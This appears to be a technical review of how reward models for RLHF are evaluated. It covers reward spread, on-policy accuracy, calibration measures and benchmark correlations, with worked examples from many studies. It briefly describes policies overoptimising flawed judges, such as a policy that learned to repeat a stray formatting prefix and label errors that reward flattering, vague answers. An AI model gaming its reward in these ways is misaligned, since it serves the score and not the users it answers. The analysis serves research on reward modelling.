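Reward spread is the variance of a reward model's rewards for responses sampled from the current policy for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. A reward model can therefore have large margins on benchmark pairs but a small spread in training if the benchmark's responses differ from each other more than the policy's do.

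Razin and colleagues prove that a small spread makes training slow. Let V be the average spread over the training prompts under the initial policy. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a chosen amount is at least

C × V^(−1/3)

where C depends on that amount, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The bound holds whether the reward in question is the proxy or the gold reward. If the spread falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient is small when the spread is small. That alone would not rule out a gradient that grew quickly once training began, so they show that the higher derivatives are small too.

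This bound is only a lower limit on training time, and shrinking all the rewards can slow training by more. Without a KL penalty, dividing every reward by 10 makes each step 10 times smaller, so training takes 10 times as long. The spread falls by a factor of 100, for which the bound guarantees only a 4.6-fold slowdown. However, the theorem assumes a fixed learning rate, and a developer could cancel this kind of slowdown by raising the rate.

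A second theorem covers policies with a separate logit for each response. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly. The accurate model ranks every response correctly, but its scores all lie in a tiny interval. The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to a single excellent response and near-zero scores, in the wrong order, to all the others. With a million possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.0002%, yet the training time is at most proportional to one over the initial probability of that excellent response.

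These constructions are extreme, but a more detailed version of the theorem covers nearly any two levels of accuracy. Razin and colleagues also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. A reward model that gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to all others works well for a policy that sometimes writes that response. If the policy almost never writes it, the spread in rewards is close to zero, so training stalls.

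### A perfectly accurate reward model that lost

To test this on language models, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a published reward model, as the gold reward and relabelled the UltraFeedback pairs with it. Their initial policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs written by other language models and on-policy pairs sampled from the Pythia policy.

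They built a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which doesn't change how the responses to any prompt are ranked. They then trained the policy with each reward model, using RLOO with two samples per prompt and about three passes over 8,284 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward spread | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
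|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, whose on-policy accuracy was between 59% and 66%. In the first couple of epochs, even the unmodified gold reward did worse than one of the learned reward models. The learned models lost this advantage with longer training, because they stopped improving the gold reward sooner and could start to lower it. Accurate reward models also moved the policy less, as measured by KL divergence, for the same increase in gold reward. The result therefore concerns the gains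 from short training runs, which are how most RLHF is done in practice.

The last column is the closest measure here to ordinary held-out accuracy, and it would have been a poor guide to training results. Among the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination were poor at raising the gold reward and tended to cause overoptimisation.

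After one epoch, the gold gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward spread, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and 0.94 with a simple average of the two. These figures come from only six reward models, and one of them, an artificial model designed to have perfect accuracy and low spread, has a large influence. Among the five trained models, spread and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so either would have predicted the gold gain about equally well. The negative correlation for accuracy therefore depends on the artificial model.

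Repeats with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results. The correlation between spread and gold gain was 0.41 when only the policy changed, 0.26 when the fine-tuning data also changed, and 0.39 when the gold reward changed instead of the data. The average of spread and accuracy had higher correlations with gold gain in the same three runs, at 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73. Both correlations were lowest in the run with different fine-tuning data, where all five trained reward models had a similar spread, so there was little variation to correlate with gold gain.

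High spread also fails when accuracy is poor. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, and these are the results for Pythia-1B with RLOO:

| Reward model | Reward spread | On-policy accuracy | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 | 0.173 |
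| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 | 0.108 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward spread and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but the smallest gain in gold reward. It had the highest spread for all six policies tested and never produced the largest gold reward gain, whether training used RLOO or GRPO. The best reward model varied by policy, as the theory predicts, though many of the differences were small.

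### What normalisation restores

The spreads in these tables are variances of normalized scores. Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so the total variance is 1 and the average spread is roughly the share of it that lies within prompts. The rest is variation between the average scores of different prompts, which gives the policy no information about which response to prefer. A spread of 0.111 means that only about 11% of the variation in scores was between responses to the same prompt.

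Measured this way, spread doesn't change when every score shrinks by the same factor, and training doesn't either. Training with the artificial reward model was slow because its scores shrank on only half the prompts, which a single multiplier could not correct.

GRPO could correct this shrinkage because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. The factor of 0.001 then cancels, except for a small effect from the tiny constant that many implementations add to the denominator. The shrunken gold reward should therefore train a policy about as well as the original. Razin and colleagues did not test this, because they used GRPO only with the public reward models. The division is impossible when every response in a group has exactly the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero, so the group contributes nothing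 to the reward-driven update.

Random label flips shrink large margins more than small ones, but GRPO also removes most of the effect of this uneven shrinkage. For example, if three responses score 0, 0.41 and 4.60, flipping 30% of labels would, in an ideal fit, shrink the margins of the higher two over the lowest to 0.16 and 0.83. GRPO's advantages would change only from −0.80, −0.61 and 1.41 to −0.92, −0.47 and 1.39.

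Normalising the scores doesn't remove their errors, and flipped labels make those errors larger relative to the real differences. At a 30% flip rate, the margin of a near tie shrinks to 40% of its clean size, but the estimation error in that margin stays about the same, because the label on a near tie is nearly random with or without the flips.

Suppose that with clean labels, real quality differences between the policy's responses have a standard deviation three times that of the noise in their scores. Suppose also that held-out pairs have quality differences three times as large as the policy's own responses do, because several different models wrote them. If both quality and noise are normally distributed, 30% flips have these effects:

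| | Clean labels | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of quality differences to noise, on-policy | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Share of reward spread that reflects quality | 90% | 59% |
| True accuracy, on-policy | 90% | 78% |
| True accuracy, held-out pairs | 96% | 91% |

Held-out accuracy falls by 5 points and on-policy accuracy by 12. GRPO rescales the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, but noise now makes up 41% of their variance instead of 10%. Each update is as large as before, but more of it is random. Multiplying the scores doesn't help because it enlarges the noise too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards did not change their results.

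*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related limit for GRPO. The average squared error of the gradient estimated for one prompt is at least proportional to

noise variance / (number of samples × reward spread)

If the noise stays the same while the spread falls to a quarter, this minimum error becomes four times as large, so the prompts on which the reward model distinguishes least between responses get the noisiest updates. Sampling four times as many responses would bring the minimum back down, but this only averages out noise that varies independently between responses. A reward model that consistently overrates a certain style would still push the policy towards that style.

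*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports an extreme case. Random sampling in the reward calculation added a variance of only about 0.00001. But when all the responses in a group should have received the same reward, GRPO scaled this noise up to a variance of 1. The advantages were then more or less random, and training failed. The researchers fixed the problem by still subtracting the group's average reward but no longer dividing by its standard deviation.

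The same change also helped in a more ordinary setting. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and a Bradley-Terry style reward model. Removing the division raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on maths problems, where a program checked the answers and the rewards contained no noise. This fits the explanation that the division amplifies noise, but the researchers did not measure the noise in their reward model. Removing the division also makes updates depend on reward scale again, so prompts with a small spread get small updates.

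*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, adjusting the rewards for each group of responses to maximize their variance without changing their average or reversing any ranking. This moves the best responses to the maximum score and the worst to the minimum, with at most one value in between. The paper reports faster training than with ordinary GRPO. The improvement must come from the new shape of the scores, which are now close to pass or fail, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so removes any direct effect of a larger variance. The adjustment can't distinguish quality from noise, so it will also push apart responses that the reward model separated by mistake.

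### Judges that gave every response full marks

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) directly compared a judge's accuracy on fixed responses with the policy trained on its rewards. The policies learned to answer science questions, each of which came with a rubric, a list of criteria such as using the right formula. A judge estimated the probability that a response met each criterion, and the weighted average of these probabilities was the reward.

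They built the judges from Qwen3 language models of different sizes by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's internal activations. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels. They measured each judge's agreement with those labels on a fixed set of responses, using macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria. They then used each judge as the reward in GRPO, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter policy, and had GPT-4o grade the trained policies on 100 held-out questions.

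| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232, so training with each of the four judges improved it. The 8B judge was the most accurate on fixed responses but produced the worst of the trained policies. The 95% confidence intervals for the 1.7B and 8B results barely overlap, although they reflect only the choice of questions, not variation between training runs.

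To look for a cause, Xie and colleagues examined the rewards that each judge gave late in training, using eight groups of four responses per judge. The 8B judge gave every response more than 0.95, and its average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B judge. They suggest that the 8B judge's nearly constant scores left GRPO with little basis for ranking the responses.

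That is plausible but incomplete. GRPO would scale up differences of 0.0005, so the policy would still receive large updates, based on differences that may have been mostly noise. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, because the measurements come from step 800, the checkpoint that was evaluated. By then, the policy may already have learned to write whatever the 8B judge scored highly. One of its responses repeated a stray formatting prefix and got zero from GPT-4o, which suggests overoptimisation.

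Spread doesn't explain the full ranking of the judges either. An 8B judge that wrote out a yes or no for each criterion had a within-group standard deviation of 0.102, larger than the 1.7B probe's, but its policy scored 0.594. The saturation may also have a simpler cause. The macro-F1 scores come from probes fitted with 2,400 labelled responses, whereas the reward probe was fitted with only 500. The 8B model has more internal activations per token, so a classifier fitted to so few examples may separate them too easily and become overconfident. Despite these doubts, a developer relying on the fixed-set scores would have chosen the worst of the four probes.

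### Which errors slow training down

Reward spread shows how far apart the scores are, but not which responses are scored wrongly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which errors matter, using the rule that a response's logit changes by its probability times its advantage.

A wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's current average reward. The advantage is then negative, so training makes the response less likely whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. The main exception is when the response is the best one available, because the policy then fails to learn it.

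Errors on improbable responses also do little harm at first, because the policy gradient weights each response's advantage by its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to nearly the same policy if they differ only on responses that are rare enough initially. This rarity threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues, so an overrated response that initially appears once in a million samples may be irrelevant in a short run but still come to dominate the policy's output in a very long one.

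Shang and colleagues' most surprising result is that underrating a mediocre response can help training. In their example, the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the policy initially writes the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 10% of the time, and each of 89 bad ones 1% of the time. These probabilities are made up, but they match the situation the researchers analyse.

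The average gold reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.89 × 1 = −0.80. Training with the gold reward, or with the mediocre response rescored as −1, starts like this:

| | Probability | Push with gold reward | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1% | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre response | 10% | 0.160 | −0.002 |
| All bad responses together | 89% | −0.178 | −0.018 |

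With correct scores, the mediocre response gets about nine times the push of the best one because the policy samples it more often, so the policy moves towards the mediocre response. Suppose it eventually writes the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time. The average reward is then 0.802, and the push on the best response has dropped from 0.018 to 0.002. The reward spread has fallen from 0.32 to 0.0004, so the policy is stuck in the kind of flat region Razin and colleagues describe. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in reaching the best response can be arbitrarily long if that response starts out rare enough.

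With the wrong score, only the best response has a positive advantage, so the policy moves straight towards it. Yet this reward model would do badly on a benchmark, because it fails to rank the mediocre response above any of the 89 bad ones, which reduces its accuracy on pairs with different gold rewards from 100% to about 50%. Its initial spread is also lower, at 0.04 instead of 0.32. This doesn't contradict the theorem about spread, which gives only a minimum training time, but it shows that a reward model with lower initial spread can be better for training.

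However, the benefit comes late. At the start of training, the average gold reward rises over 300 times faster with the correct scores, because moving from bad responses to a mediocre one is a large improvement. The correct scores are therefore the better choice for a developer who can train only briefly or would be satisfied with responses that have a gold reward of 0.8.

The proof assumes that training on one response doesn't affect the others, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so the similarity between responses also matters. If the mediocre response is correct except for a careless last step, making it more likely probably makes the fully correct solution more likely too. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not block progress when its features resemble those of the best response, but can block it completely when the features are opposed.

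The same mechanism makes some errors worse than they look. The familiar cause of overoptimisation is a bad response that scores above the best one, but a bad response can also do damage when its score is merely above average. Suppose the common response in the example has a gold reward of −1 and the reward model gives it 0.8. The policy stalls as before, but this time on a bad response. The error doesn't lower accuracy, because the best response still scores highest and the other responses are equally bad, so no ranking of them counts as wrong.

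Label errors could produce this pattern if they consistently favour a common kind of response, such as a vague answer that flatters the user. Randomly flipped labels are less likely to cause it, although chance errors in a small dataset could raise the score of a response that the policy often generates.

Shang and colleagues found some evidence of stalling in language models. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two formatting constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained it with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. In other cases with an equally lopsided start, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit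 but failed with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because it almost never satisfied both constraints by chance.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers don't have gold rewards, so they can't sort a reward model's mistakes into harmful and harmless ones directly. Shang and colleagues propose a version of accuracy that forgives some of the mistakes that are unlikely to matter. They call it harm-aware ranking accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if

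r_l < max(r_w, average reward of the policy)

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and the average covers responses that the current policy samples for the same prompt. If there are several rejected responses, the highest-scoring one takes the place of r_l.

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. If the policy's responses have an average reward of 0.9, harm-aware accuracy excludes the mistake, because training would make both responses less likely. If the average is 0.3, harm-aware accuracy includes it, because training would push the policy towards the rejected response. Calculating the measure requires fresh samples from the policy for each prompt, but this takes far less compute than a training run. The measure's value also changes as the policy improves.

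Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs the policy was likely to generate, but this did not consistently help. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gold gain better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlation stayed below 0.4.

Harm-aware accuracy doesn't solve several of the problems in this section. It differs from ordinary accuracy only by excluding some mistakes, so it is never lower, and it can't detect a common bad response that scores above average but below the preferred one. It also can't detect uniform shrinkage, because multiplying all the scores by a positive number scales both sides of the inequality equally. Finally, it still relies on the test labels. If a label is reversed and the reward model ranks the pair correctly, harm-aware accuracy counts a mistake unless the better response scores below the policy's average.

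## What calibration shows and what it hides

Calibration measures how closely the preference probabilities implied by a reward model's scores match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives one response an 80% chance of winning in each of 1,000 pairs, about 800 of those responses should win. Unlike accuracy, calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Flipped labels in the training data pull predicted probabilities towards one half, and a calibration check can reveal them only if its own labels don't contain the same flips.

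### Three measures on four pairs

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often those predictions came true:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Log loss is the average loss that reward model training minimises. Lower is better for both.

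Here are the results for the invented reward models A and B, which each ranked three of four pairs correctly:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the preferred response wins | 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.38 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.52, 0.48 |
| ECE with ten bins | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| ECE with two bins | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Brier score | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Log loss | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With ten bins, A's two most confident predictions share a bin. They average 0.91 and both were correct, so the gap is 0.09. The third prediction has a gap of 0.14. On the fourth pair, A gave the wrong response a 62% chance, so the gap is 0.62. Weighting these gaps by a half, a quarter and a quarter gives an ECE of 0.24. With two bins, the mistake shares a bin with the three correct predictions, and its gap mostly cancels against theirs. Four pairs are far too few for a real test, but ECE depends on the choice of bins in larger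 samples too, whereas the Brier score and log loss don't use bins.

These ECE figures count each pair in both orders. Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response an 80% chance in eight pairs out of ten and a 20% chance in the other two. The response it rates higher always gets 80% and is the preferred one in eight pairs out of ten, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But if an evaluator counts each pair only once, with the preferred response first, the observed frequency is 100% in both bins, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

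Shen and colleagues avoid this by entering each pair twice, once in each order. The 80% bin then holds eight wins and two losses, the 20% bin holds two wins and eight losses, and the ECE is zero. The order doesn't affect the Brier score or log loss.

An ECE of zero is not much of an achievement, though. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, and with both orders counted, exactly 50% of those predictions come true. The Brier score doesn't reward this. If each bin contains identical predictions, it splits into

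Brier score = 0.25 + miscalibration − resolution

where miscalibration is the average squared gap between prediction and frequency, and resolution is the average squared distance of the frequencies from one half. The constant prediction scores 0.25. The calibrated model with ten pairs scores 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, show that two judges with nearly the same ECE can differ in how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones. Both judges estimate the probability that an answer is correct. One used the next-token probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter language model, and the other was a version of the same model trained to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. After calibration with the same 100 labels, their ECEs on one benchmark were 0.059 and 0.058. Yet the trained version scored a correct answer above a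 wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the original, and its Brier score was 0.184 instead of 0.222.

### Why the result depends on whose labels are used

A reward model trained on labels flipped at random with probability ε learns p' = ε + (1 − 2ε)p instead of the true preference probability p. If the test labels are flipped at the same rate, p' also matches the frequencies in the test data, so the reward model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is underconfident on trusted labels.

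Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.9. An ideal fit to clean labels predicts 60% and 90%, and an ideal fit to labels with 30% flips predicts 54% and 66%. Testing both reward models on both kinds of labels gives:

| Training labels | ECE, flipped test labels | ECE, trusted labels | Brier, flipped test labels | Brier, trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.15 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.165 |
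| 30% flipped | 0 | 0.15 | 0.236 | 0.196 |

The two reward models rank every pair the same way, so accuracy can't distinguish them on either set of labels. On flipped test labels, the sound reward model looks badly overconfident, and its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the best expected score comes from reporting the true probability under the process that produced the test labels, including the flips.

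When a held-out split comes from a faulty pipeline, the fault can therefore be even harder to detect from ECE than from accuracy. In this example, a developer who moved from a clean batch of data to one with flipped labels would see accuracy fall from 75% to 60%, while ECE stayed at zero.

Trusted labels can distort a calibration check if they are decided by majority vote. If five careful annotators vote on each pair, a response that 60% of annotators prefer wins the vote 68% of the time, and one that 90% prefer wins 99% of the time. A reward model that predicts individual choices perfectly will look underconfident against the majority labels, even if no labels were flipped. A developer should collect the trusted labels the same way as the training labels, but more carefully, or keep the individual votes.

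### Flips that improved ECE

Shen and colleagues found that flipping training labels improved calibration. They trained Llama2-7B-chat on UltraFeedback and measured its expected calibration error (ECE) on pairs from RewardBench, whose labels they left unchanged. ECE fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30% of the training labels flipped.

The argument above does not cover this case, because it assumes a reward model that is well calibrated before the flips, and this one was overconfident on RewardBench. The flips pulled its predictions towards one half, which happened to bring them closer to the observed frequencies even though the test labels did not share the flips.

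A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model gives its favourites a 93% chance, but they win only 75% of the time. Suppose also that flips pull 93% towards one half according to the usual formula and leave the ranking intact:

| Flip rate | Average prediction | Observed frequency | ECE | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
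| 20% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 3.2 |

ECE falls and then rises because it measures the size of each gap but not its direction. An ECE of 0.08 or 0.09 could mean moderate overconfidence at 10% flips or moderate underconfidence at 30%. The fall from 0.18 to 0.08 in this example is close to the one Shen and colleagues measured, but we can't tell from their two ECE figures whether their reward model had also become underconfident.

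Unlike ECE, the calibration slope shows the direction of miscalibration. It is the number a for which σ(a × margin) best fits the observed choices. A slope below 1 means the margins are too large and the reward model is overconfident, and a slope above 1 means they are too small. The slope rises at every step in the table, which makes it a better candidate than ECE for a check on label noise.

A single slope can't fully describe the damage from label flips, because flips shrink large margins more than small ones. A slope near 1 also doesn't prove that the labels are clean, as the row for 20% flips shows.

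Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset should report the expected calibration error (ECE) of reward models trained on it. This is useful, but a lower ECE doesn't always mean better data. Training on a version of UltraFeedback with 30% of its labels reversed gave a lower ECE than training on the original.

### Does better calibration give a better policy?

Wen and colleagues tested this with their ten reward models trained at different flip rates, which took turns as the gold reward. They measured how much of the attainable gold gain each of the other nine achieved. For every prompt they scored five responses, formed all ten possible pairs, and calculated ECE and accuracy from the same pairs. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with policy results:

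| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.67 |

ECE was also only slightly better than chance for choosing a reward model for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues scored each choice as 1 divided by the rank of the resulting policy, so always finding the best policy would score 1. Choosing by accuracy averaged 0.65, choosing by ECE averaged 0.36, and choosing at random among nine candidates would average 0.31.

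The weak result for best-of-n is unsurprising, since stretching the scores changes ECE but not which response is selected. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so the scale of the rewards could not change the balance between reward and penalty. As the flip rate rises, a reward model's confidence and its agreement with the gold reward both fall, so the gap between them can grow or shrink. The experiment is strong evidence against using ECE to rank reward models trained on noisy labels, but weaker evidence that calibration never matters, because neither method depended much on the size of the margins.

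Several studies from 2026 are more favourable to calibration. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted the scores of each prompt's four responses into probabilities that each response was the best, then calculated ECE with ten bins. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more a matter of degree in the first two domains, so confidence can follow quality more closely.

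Some of this correlation may be simple arithmetic. A reward model that is always almost certain of its top choice has an ECE, calculated this way, of half its error rate. If most models on the leaderboard are very overconfident, ECE will largely repeat what accuracy already shows. The published formula is also a problem because it divides each raw score by the sum of the four, and Bradley-Terry scores can be negative. They need exponentiating first, and the results are meaningful only if the actual calculation did this. The study didn't train any policies.

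*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and also trained policies. Its reward models were built from 186,000 examples of feedback that users gave in ordinary chatbot conversations, such as pointing out an error. On the RM-Bench benchmark, WildReward had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM. Its accuracy was also higher when its margins were larger, at 87% on the half of pairs with the largest margins and below 80% over all pairs. Each reward model was then used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy and trains on pairs of them. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM.

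Calibration can't be the direct cause of that difference. For each prompt, the training procedure took the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses and discarded the scores, so any reward model with the same ranking would have produced the same training pairs. The ECE comparison also would not reveal a uniform shrinkage in margins. Before calculating ECE, Peng and colleagues used half the benchmark to fit a multiplier and an offset that turned margins into probabilities. This step, known as Platt scaling, corrects such shrinkage.

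### Disagreement, margins and PPO

Small margins can also reflect honest disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry reward model has no other way to represent a split vote. They trained reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair. One version learned from the share of votes for each response, and the other only from the majority choice. These are the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences:

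| Training data | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority | Brier, vote shares | Brier, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| HelpSteer2 | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| PersonalLLM | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.262 | 0.310 |

Training on majority choices hardly changed accuracy, but it made the Brier score clearly worse on three of the four datasets. Several of these reward models scored worse than 0.25, the Brier score of a constant 50% prediction, even though they ranked more than half the pairs correctly. The Brier score showed the loss of information in the training labels here because the benchmark's labels came from a different source.

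Fang and colleagues also tested larger, 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref, with a separate reward model as the gold reward. In best-of-n selection with up to 64 responses, the majority and vote-share versions gave similar results. In PPO, the policy trained with the majority version soon got worse, while the one trained with the vote-share version held up better. Calibration seems to have mattered for policy-gradient training but not for selection, as one would expect if the size of the margins was the problem.

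A third reward model makes that reading less certain. It predicted a mean reward r and a standard deviation s for each response, so that

P(response 1 preferred) = Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(s_1² + s_2²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This model can represent disagreement with a large s instead of a small margin. Its Brier score on PPE-P was 0.242, close to the vote-share version's 0.236 and far better than the majority version's 0.295, yet its policy also deteriorated quickly in PPO.

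Reward scale may be a better explanation than calibration. Doubling every r and s leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so preference labels don't determine how large the mean rewards should be. The majority version also had larger margins than the vote-share version. All the PPO runs used the same KL coefficient, 0.02, so larger rewards would have made the KL penalty weaker relative to the rewards. Repeating the runs with matched reward scales would help settle this.

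### Calibration during training

Nearly all these measurements use fixed responses. Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured calibration on-policy, while GRPO was training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on maths problems. They used their two judges as rewards in separate runs, after calibrating both on the same 1,024 answers from four other language models and then freezing them. Each run lasted 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers, which they checked against an answer key:

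| | Trained judge | Original model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH500 | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The policy started at 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems. Training on the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and training on random rewards raised it to 72.8%. The trained judge's 1.3-point lead over the original judge has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so halving the calibration error may have made no difference to the policy. Each reward had only one training run.

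Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that in 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so there was no correct answer to favour over a wrong one. The trained judge's advantage could help only in the other 43%. In groups with a single correct answer, the trained judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the original judge.

Both judges underestimated the policy's accuracy, by 4 to 6 points for the trained judge and 9 to 13 for the original. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so an underestimate shared by a whole group doesn't affect the policy. This version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward gaps within a group could still matter. Because the trained judge also ranked answers better, even a clear lead would not have isolated the effect of calibration.

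Good calibration did not carry over to harder problems. In a separate run on problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the trained judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Its ECE rose to 0.11, although it still gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one 89% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers. They tried a similar correction on programming problems, where fitting the judge's two calibration parameters to 100 labelled answers cut ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

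## How well reward-model benchmarks predict policy quality

A benchmark score helps a developer choose a reward model only if higher-scoring reward models tend to produce better policies. To test this, researchers score several reward models on a benchmark, use each one to train the same policy or select from its responses, and correlate the benchmark scores with the quality of the results. The published correlations for accuracy range from below zero to 0.87. Most are based on fewer than 20 reward models, because testing each model usually requires a separate training run.

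### Best-of-n is easier to predict than PPO

The study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to ordinary label noise. They trained ten reward models with different fractions of the training labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold reward, both to label the test pairs and to evaluate each policy. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On pairs from RewardBench, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO.

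Wen and colleagues expected this gap because best-of-n changes the policy's output less than PPO does. But the gap depends on the test set, since accuracy predicted both outcomes about equally well on the five-response test set from their calibration comparison.

Both sets of figures come from favourable conditions that a developer would not have. The label flips were nested, so training sets with 5% and 15% flips differed on exactly 10% of their labels. The reward models therefore varied mainly in how much random noise they had learned, which is the kind of error that accuracy measures best. The test labels also agreed perfectly with the judge used to evaluate the policies. Even under these conditions, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

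In a much wider comparison, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had not yet had preference training. The prompts came from seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it picked.

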